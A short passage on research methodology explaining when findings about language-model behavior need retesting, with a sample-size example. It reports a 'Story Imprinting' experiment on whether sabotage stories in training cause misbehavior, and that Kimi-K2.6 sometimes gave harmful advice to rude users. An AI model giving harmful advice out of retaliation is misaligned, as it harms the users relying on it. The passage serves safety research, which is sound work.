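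A theory needs a new test when developers change how they train their models, especially if they have trained them against the behavior in question. It also needs one when it was tested on short chats and is now applied to long tasks with tools, or when a new model may have read about the original experiment. Technical changes can matter a lot. The critical periods in image networks, for example, depended partly on the training schedule.

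The new test can often be small. If an old model showed a behavior in 30% of runs under one condition and 10% under another, about 60 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the same difference in a new model. The new model also needs its own control. *Story Imprinting* repeated its sabotage experiment on Kimi-K2.6 and found that the model sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even when its training included no sabotage stories. It seemed to treat the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice, and gave in. Without this control, researchers would have wrongly blamed the stories for some of the harmful advice.
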